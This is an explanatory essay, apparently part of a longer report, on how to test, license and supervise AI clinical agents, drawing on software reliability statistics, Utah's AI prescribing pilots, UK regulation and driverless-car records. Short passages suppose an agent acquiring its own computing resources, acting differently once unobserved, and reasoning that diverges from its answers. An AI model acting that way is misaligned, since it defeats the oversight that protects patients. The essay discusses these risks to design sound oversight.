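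Public AI safety tests don't look much like ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Exam writers also tend to produce many cases from one template, changing the patient's age or the wording. An agent that fails one of these will probably fail others, so each extra case adds less information. Statisticians approximate the loss with the design effect:

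design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template, and ρ measures how strongly results within a template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 25 cases per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. An exam of 300 such cases gives about as much information as 88 independent cases, so an agent that passes every case could still plausibly have an error rate of up to about 3.4%.

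The kind of error matters too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied driverless-car records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A medical board would have the same problem if its records didn't distinguish between an agent sending a healthy patient to the hospital and sending home a patient who was having a heart attack.

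### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

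*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

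An AI agent in a clinic looks easier to test than either. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for programs that act slowly in real life but can be tested quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected testing time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. An agent that sees a patient every ten minutes is slow in this sense. If each simulated case takes one minute, a thousand copies could run 300,000 cases in five hours.

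Grading the cases would take much longer. If a doctor needs five minutes to check each one, 300,000 cases would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A second AI could do most of the grading, but if it has the same blind spot as the agent, it will miss the errors that are most important to find.

### What the board already knows

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian calculation starts with what the board knew before the test and updates it with the result. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give the program only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have the same confidence in a billion more.

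In December 2025, a critic on a mailing list for safety engineers claimed that the RAND report's numbers had been chosen to fit its conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. But nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first, so Strigini thinks the more realistic question is how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence people already have.

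Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a cautious way to answer it. An assessor states only how confident they are, θ, that the error rate is at or below some ambitious goal, ε. The method then assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't stated. After n flawless cases, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than the required limit p is at least

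θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the required limit is 1 in 100,000 and the developer was aiming for one in a million. The board needs this many flawless cases to become 95% confident that the agent meets the limit:

| Confidence before the test that the agent met the developer's goal | Flawless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

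Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the testing. But a board that is already 95% sure the agent is safe enough doesn't need the test at all, so whether it should certify the agent depends on whether that initial confidence is justified.

A developer's good record doesn't justify much confidence in its next model. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models, that is 90%. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Medical boards have seen many thousands of similarly trained graduates go into practice, which is probably why a few hundred exam questions seem enough for doctors.

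Zhao and colleagues expect stronger prior evidence to come from simple safety systems that engineers can check by ordinary methods, such as a system that brings a car to a stop. For a prescribing agent, a small conventional program could block any dose above a fixed limit. That would justify a lot of confidence about overdoses, but it wouldn't help show that the agent recognizes heart attacks.

Kaur's approach to testing AI models accounts for the prior odds that a model is safe and how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If an unsafe model produces harmful output 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5% of the time, the regulator needs 915 trials without harmful output to approve a model. If both rates are 100 times lower, it needs 92,097.

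### One flaw in every clinic

Suppose 1,000 newly licensed doctors each have a 5% chance of being unfit despite passing the exam. About 50 will be unfit, and the other 950 will be competent. If one AI model with the same 5% chance serves all their patients instead, there is a 95% chance that no patient gets an unfit practitioner and a 5% chance that every patient does. The average share of patients with an unfit practitioner is the same, but the worst case is far worse. If the board then suspends the model's license, all 1,000 practices lose their practitioner on the same day.

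Lohn notes that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against a failure across the whole fleet but makes testing all of them in depth too slow and expensive. A board can test a single model far more thoroughly than any doctor, who could not complete 300,000 test cases in a career. Lohn therefore thought in 2020 that standards for certifying software suited AI better than those for licensing operators, at least in the near term.

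Patterns of error are also easier to see in a model that treats many people. A doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year and makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 cases will make it about once every three years, and may never notice a pattern. A model with the same error rate that sees a million patients a year will make the mistake about 100 times, and its developer can then correct every copy at once. But these advantages depend on someone doing the deep testing and collecting reports from all the clinics, while the flaw reaches every clinic even if no one does.

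Using several models would restore only some of the diversity. In Kirchberger's study of the German medical exam, two models from different companies each made 27 mistakes, 16 of which they shared. Suppose a clinic has a second model check the first, and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about once in a million cases. If they shared mistakes as often as those two models did, both would be wrong about 600 times in a million. The second model would still catch around 40% of the first one's errors, but a clinic that assumed independence would have underestimated how often both are wrong several hundredfold.

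Ordinary software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work separately tend to go wrong on the same ones. The same is probably true of medical cases.

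### Trying again until something passes

If a candidate that should fail has a 20% chance of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is about 49% over three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and about 89% over ten.

A person's repeated attempts at an exam aren't really independent. Someone who never thinks to ask about nausea will probably make the same mistake next month, and someone who studies in between may deserve to pass. Unlike a human candidate, a developer can enter 20 slightly different versions of an agent and sell whichever one passes. If all 20 make serious errors 1% of the time, each has about a 5% chance of a flawless 300-case exam, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

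The board can correct for this by roughly doubling the number of flawless cases it requires from each version, from 300 to about 600, which brings the chance that any of the 20 gets through back down to 5%. It has to know how many versions the developer will enter, but not how many the developer tried privately, as long as every official exam uses new, secret cases. A version that did well in private trials by luck is no more likely to be lucky on new cases.

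A developer might also fix the fault behind each failure and restart the count from zero. Each restart gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, so the board should keep the earlier failures on record. Those failures may also be informative, as they were for the California lawyers who took more than one attempt to pass the bar exam.

A licensed agent also gets many tries, including at things it should never do. To test for a dangerous ability, such as acquiring its own computing resources, developers divide the task into steps and let the agent try each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed all ten tries at each of four steps. The paper calculates how many more tries the agent could have before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 tries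 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure. A board should therefore find out whether an agent can save its work between sessions before deciding how much to rely on a clean test record.

### When an update makes a new agent

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a claim about reliability only if testers ran the same version of the software. Under that rule, every update would reset the count of flawless cases to zero. Developers would also have a reason to leave known flaws alone, because fixing one would erase their test record.

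The strict rule has a sound basis, though. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault and make the program worse, with no limit on how much worse. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterward without the fix causing a failure.

According to Zhao and colleagues, if a car's simple safety system stays the same and holds down the overall accident rate, assessors might, as a first approximation, treat small updates to the driving software as no change. After a thorough retraining or redesign, they should assume that the car has a new failure rate and use the old evidence only as far as they can justify linking it to that rate. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a car that moves to a new setting. Its earlier safe driving still raises confidence, but each additional mile adds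 less. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

Companies that run AI agents need a quicker check. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that experts turn each failure in real use into a permanent test case. A new version passes a case only if it succeeds in all of three to five runs. This should catch many old faults that come back. It is much less useful for measuring how often the agent fails, because an agent that gets a case wrong 20% of the time would still pass all five runs about a third of the time.

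The method also compares versions on the same cases, using a statistical test that counts only the cases where their results differ. A licensing board could save work the same way. If it ran the old and new versions on 300,000 cases and they took the same action in 299,000, experts would have to review only the other 1,000. Some of the differences would be random variation, so the board would need to run those cases several times.

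A reasonable rule might require this comparison after any change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. It might also require a full exam with new cases when the developer replaces the underlying model or wants a wider scope of practice. The yearly retest that Bressman and colleagues propose would not be enough on its own, because an agent that changes every month would go through 11 untested versions between exams.

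## What can supervised practice show that an exam cannot?

Supervised practice can show how an agent treats the patients who come in, whom an exam can only imitate, including whether it asks them the right questions and calls a doctor in time. But a few hundred supervised cases will include very few where a mistake could kill someone, and the results depend on reviewers, who tend to approve too much. Driverless cars have the longest public record of supervised practice for AI, which shows how much real-world data can add to a driving test and what it can miss.

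### Independence one task at a time

Hospitals reduce their supervision of residents gradually during training. US residency rules distinguish direct supervision, where the senior doctor is with the trainee, from indirect supervision, where the senior doctor is available to help. Under the loosest arrangement, oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care afterward.

In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed making these decisions task by task. An "entrustable professional activity" is a task that supervisors let a trainee do alone once they trust the trainee with it. A trainee starts by watching, then acts with a supervisor present, then with one nearby, then alone, and finally supervises others. A resident might prescribe antibiotics alone but still need a supervisor in the room when draining fluid from a lung. The Association of American Medical Colleges lists 13 such activities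 that new graduates should be able to do without a supervisor beside them. They include entering prescriptions, handing a patient over to a colleague, and recognizing a patient who needs urgent care.

Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008) found that supervisors consider trainees' skill and also whether they know their limits, are conscientious and tell the truth. A resident who reports a normal abdomen when the supervisor finds it rigid will get closer supervision on everything else. An exam offers few chances to discover inaccurate reports like this. Supervisors could check far more of an AI agent's reports than a resident's, by comparing what the agent wrote in the chart with the record of what it did.

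### Can supervisors judge who is ready?

Supervisors' judgments are less reliable than this system requires. In a 1992 experiment, Noel and colleagues showed 203 faculty physicians a video of a resident examining a patient, with mistakes written into the script. Physicians who used a blank form noted only about a third of the important strengths and weaknesses. A form that prompted them for specific observations raised this to about 60%.

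It also helps to ask supervisors how closely they would need to supervise a trainee, a judgment they already make every day. Weller and colleagues (2014) analyzed 338 assessments in which anesthesiologists rated this for the trainee on a specific case. These ratings were much more consistent than ordinary performance scores in earlier studies, and they identified some trainees who were doing worse than expected.

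Consistent ratings can still be wrong, or have no effect on who graduates. In a study by George and colleagues (2017), surgeons at 14 US programs rated residents after more than 10,000 operations. They judged final-year residents ready to practice or better in 77% of the ratings for core operations. Nearly all final-year residents graduate, even though the other 23% of ratings fell below that level. Gray's team found that supervisors' final ratings of hospitalists had no clear association with deaths among the hospitalists' patients.

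Closer supervision doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Finn and colleagues (2018) randomly varied how much senior doctors joined residents on their rounds at a Boston hospital. The medical error rate was 91 per 1,000 patient-days with more supervision and 108 with the usual amount, a difference that chance could explain.

A few dozen supervisors might rate a resident, and a couple of lenient ones can change the result. Hundreds of doctors in different clinics could rate the same version of an AI agent, so individual leniency would mostly average out. But averaging would not correct for a tendency that nearly all of them share, such as trusting a fluent explanation.

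### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has begun to apply staged independence to AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from some state rules for one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In January 2026, the startup Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under a 12-month agreement.

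The patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) also requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI before the system discusses their request.

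Reports differ on how many of the AI's prescription renewals physicians check before it acts alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes a review of the first 250 patients and a list of 192 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Under the first account, if each patient renews one drug, physicians check an average of 1.3 renewals per drug and may see none for some drugs.

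In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For every 100 requests, they disagreed with about six or seven renewals that would have gone to a pharmacy without their review.

Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News (2026)), which implies a disagreement rate of 1%. In real use the disagreement rate was 9%, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. An exam, or a company's own test on old cases, would not have revealed the higher rate.

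The 9% measures how often physicians disagreed with the AI, which is different from how often the AI was wrong. Some physicians may have wanted a recent blood test that others would have skipped. To interpret the figure, the state would need a second physician to decide the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's answer. If two physicians also disagree 9% of the time, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague would. But the 91% agreement may overstate the AI's performance, because the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians and knew what the AI had recommended. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the state has started an independent review.

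### The objections, and a second pilot

Members of Utah's medical licensing board felt blindsided by the state's AI prescription-renewal pilot, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), and the board asked the state to suspend it. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase (ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*). That reply addresses the concern about patients in the first phase, but not about what happens afterward.

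The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. According to Becker's, patients with substance use disorders might manipulate the system, and the AI might miss a drug interaction or a subtle clinical sign that a physician would notice. A renewal is often the only time anyone asks whether the patient should still be taking the drug. As a further check, pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

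In October, Utah began a second pilot, where an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Medical residents similarly move from direct supervision to oversight. Acne is a sensible place to start because the AI can prescribe only a few topical treatments and most mistakes should be mild and reversible.

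After the 100th patient, a reviewer can correct a mistake but can no longer prevent it. The patient counts are also too small to offer much protection against rare errors. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500.

A weekly sample can take a long time to catch a rare, serious error. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 patients a week and makes one serious error a week, and a physician checks a random 5% of its cases. On average, 20 weeks would pass and 20 patients would be harmed before one of the errors appeared in the sample. Reviewers could do better by choosing cases with warning signs, such as a patient who came back within days. They should especially check cases that the agent closed as routine, because no clinician has seen those.

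### L-plates for AI

The UK may soon use staged independence across its health system. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up an independent commission in 2025, which published 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (September 2026). The two doctors who led the commission write in the foreword that any technology has to prove its worth and that trust "must be earned."

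One recommendation is to authorize new AI models in stages. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. A new model would work under close supervision and tight limits, and would get fuller authorization only after it had been shown to be safe in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stage could happen at healthcare providers that had shown they were ready for AI.

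The commission's main reason is that the current rules suit products that don't change much, whereas AI may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals. It therefore also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, a public way to look up safety incidents, and stronger enforcement powers. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists version control among the main recommendations, which would let investigators identify the version of a model used in a patient's care.

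The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance doesn't mean Britain will soon have AI practicing alone, since the public told the commission that it wanted AI to support clinicians, not replace them. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

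The comparison with L-plates is slightly misleading, because a British learner has to pass a driving test before taking the plates off, however many hours they have practiced. The commission's early stage is equivalent to driving with L-plates, but an agent would still need an equivalent of the test. A board could set an exam at the end of that stage to cover rare cases that did not come up in practice.

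### Building the case for a license

Counting patients is a crude way to decide when an agent is ready. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a more careful method, intended for military systems that nobody could test in every situation. It comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that advises the US government. The method starts from the ordinary driver's license, which is granted on several kinds of evidence and covers certain vehicles on public roads, but isn't meant to prove that the driver is safe.

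One of their examples is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make it misjudge its speed, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. The method would apply to it roughly as follows:

1. The developer makes an explicit claim, such as "the drone will not crash into obstacles," and breaks it into smaller ones, such as "it can detect buildings in flight."
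2. Testers gather evidence. Some of it concerns how the developer built the drone, and some comes from tests and earlier flights. For each test, they need a standard of good behavior, a way to compare the drone's behavior with it, and a score.
3. The developer writes an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the drone stays on course in light winds, and flat terrain has little for it to hit.
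4. The authority licenses the drone only where the argument holds, which at first means light winds over flat terrain. Later licenses could add stronger winds or obstacles, but not both together. General operations come last.
5. Monitors compare the drone's behavior with the standard during real flights, and a growing mismatch can trigger a recall.
6. Testers recertify the drone periodically, and after changes to its design or learned behavior.

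The fourth step is the most instructive because it shows that conditions a drone can handle separately may be dangerous together. A drone blown off course over an empty field does little harm, and one that holds its course can fly between buildings. The drone could therefore pass separate tests for wind and obstacles and still crash when it meets both. Similarly, an agent might manage diabetes well and recognize an ordinary heart attack, but miss a heart attack in a patient with diabetes, because people with diabetes are more likely to have one without the usual chest pain.

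For Bergman's rural clinic, the claim might be that the agent never closes a case of possible heart trouble without an electrocardiogram or a call to a doctor. The evidence would include the exam, simulated patients and supervised cases. This seems better than relying on the exam score alone, because someone has to write down what the score is supposed to show and which gaps the other evidence fills.

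The method would be harder to use for clinical agents than for drones. A drone can measure the wind and turn back, but an agent has no instrument for detecting that a case is no longer routine, so it needs judgment just to know whether it is still within its license. A board could reduce this problem by defining the license's scope with facts that ordinary software can check, such as the patient's age, the drug and the diagnoses already on file. Utah's drug lists do part of this.

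Evidence about the agent's reasons is harder to get. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, imagines a vehicle that hits a tree. It may not have seen the tree, recognized it, or known that it can't drive through trees. It may have planned its path badly, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. Each explanation predicts different failures elsewhere, so testers need to record the system's internal decisions as well as its behavior. Tate thinks regulators could then trust the system in untested situations, because they would know it was acting for the right reasons. Recording these decisions is difficult with today's language models, since their written reasoning often has little to do with their answers.

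Tate and colleagues also describe a safety check that became part of the product. On the Boeing 787, software corrected misaligned data packets from the plane's transponder, but nobody monitored that software, so the developers didn't know how often the data went wrong. If a program at the clinic blocks an agent's dangerous doses, someone should count the blocks. An agent that the program blocks 50 times a week is probably making other mistakes that the program doesn't check for.

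They acknowledged in 2016 that existing methods could not yet support the use of systems that keep learning, and that little practical guidance existed on building the arguments. A company could also fill a long document with easily proved claims, so the method needs a regulator who asks what is missing.

### Fourteen miles and 57 million miles

Automated cars have taken driving tests and also have a crash record. In May 2012, Nevada officials gave a Google car the first such state test in the US, a drive of about 14 miles in Las Vegas. *IEEE Spectrum* later obtained the records and reported that the car passed, although Google had chosen the route and its engineers had to take control twice.

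Even a perfect 14-mile drive would have shown almost nothing about how often the car would crash. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A driver who crashed ten times as often would still complete 14 miles without a crash more than 99.9% of the time. The test could show only that the car could follow a lane, obey signals and make turns.

Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan asked in 2015 whether self-driving cars should go through graduated licensing, which keeps new teenage drivers off the road in risky conditions, such as at night. They thought the usual reason for it didn't apply, because teenagers improve with experience and maturity, while a car's software doesn't improve just by driving more. But they thought graduated licensing would make sense if a manufacturer limited its cars to certain conditions until it had better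 hardware or software.

A medical residency trains doctors as well as testing them, and some weak first-year residents become good doctors. But an agent whose model doesn't change will be no better on its 500th patient than on its first, so supervised practice can only show how good such an agent already is. The developer could use the results to update it, but then some of the evidence would be about an older version.

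In 2019, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, examined how regulators could adapt human licensing exams for autonomous vehicles. People applying for a driver's license take vision, knowledge and road tests. These tests are hard to adapt because examiners take for granted that people can reason through situations the tests didn't include.

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test center, has proposed a two-part driver's test for self-driving cars. The first part checks basic maneuvers, much as a human test does. The second puts the car among simulated drivers who do dangerous things far more often than real drivers do. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Liu's team reported that this method could cut the driving needed to estimate a crash rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The estimated crash rate is correct only if the simulation includes the right dangers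 at roughly the right frequencies.

Sebastian Pfotenhauer and colleagues, writing in *Science Robotics* in 2026, offer a different argument for exams, that a familiar test may build public trust better than a technical checklist. That is plausible, since nearly everyone knows what a driving test involves. But a test can make people trust a car more without making it safer, and Nevada's test shows how little a pass can mean.

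The crash data are much stronger evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, differences that no road test could have shown. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were so few of these crashes.

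The study's results depend on how well the researchers matched the human benchmark to the places where Waymo drives, and Waymo updated its software while those miles were driven. The 56.7 million miles are also only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be necessary to assess the death rate. Still, differences this large are hard to explain by imperfect matching alone.

Data like these will be harder to get in medicine. Crashes are usually obvious within seconds, and US companies have to report serious ones to the federal government. If an agent wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may go to another hospital a week later, and the agent's operator may never hear about it. Before a board relies on monitoring, it needs a way to link the agent's decisions with later hospital and death records.

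Staged permission can also fail, as it did with Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. In 2022 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state allowed paid rides across the city at all hours. Less than two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the type of collision, and the car then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

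Millions of earlier driverless miles had not prepared Cruise's software for that situation. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A regulator's monitoring is only as good as the reports the regulator receives, and the company running the system usually has most of the data.

### When reviewers stop looking

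People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it properly. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB called this automation complacency and blamed Uber for not monitoring its operators well enough.

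Wrong suggestions from an AI can also mislead doctors who are concentrating on the task. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right about 45% of the time and the least experienced about 20%.

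Mistakes that reviewers miss can badly distort the results of a supervised period. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 500 cases, an error rate of 4%, and its reviewers notice 45% of them. They will report nine mistakes, a rate of 1.8%, and the agent may get more independence because they missed the other 11.

A board can measure the problem by planting mistakes. Airports already do this to security screeners, with X-ray machines that sometimes add the image of a weapon to a passenger's bag. If reviewers catch 18 of 40 planted errors, they are catching about 45%. The estimated number of real errors is then the number they found divided by that rate:

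9 ÷ 0.45 = 20

This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. The reviewers also have to know that some cases are fake, though not which ones, and someone has to remove the fakes before they reach a pharmacy.

Reviewers can also judge an agent too harshly. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged most of the AI's advice to be sound, and when clinicians ignored it, they often had no good reason. A board that counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake would therefore underrate a good agent. To avoid this, it could ask specialists to judge a sample of the disagreements without telling them which opinion came from the AI.

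### Easy early cases and late harms

An agent's first cases often differ from its later ones. A developer will naturally start in a well-run clinic with keen staff, and patients who volunteer to see an AI may be younger and healthier than those who don't. Once the agent has its license, busier clinics will use it for sicker patients. A board could require a minimum number of supervised cases of each important kind, such as those involving older patients with several illnesses, before the license covers them. This would take longer in a small rural clinic, which may see a particular problem only twice a year.

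The agent may also behave differently once it knows that nobody is checking its work. A resident inevitably knows when supervision ends, but an agent doesn't have to be told. Its operator could keep the instructions and tools identical at every stage, so that the agent has as few clues as possible about whether a doctor will review the case.

Some harms appear only after the supervised period ends. If an agent keeps renewing a blood pressure drug without noticing that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, the patient may feel fine for a year. Reviewers can catch this early only by checking whether the agent asked for the right blood tests, because the outcome will be known too late. Utah's renewal pilot lasts 12 months, which is too short to observe many consequences of treating a chronic disease.

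Patients bear the risk of gathering this evidence, but much of it can come from running the agent silently alongside doctors, which exposes them to almost no risk. This can reveal common mistakes, but the agent can't ask its own questions, so the test can't show whether the agent would have found out about the nausea. Some patients eventually have to be the first to talk to it. At Bergman's rural clinic, they may agree mainly because the alternative is a long drive. They should at least have a clinician reviewing each decision before it takes effect, and an easy way to reach that clinician.
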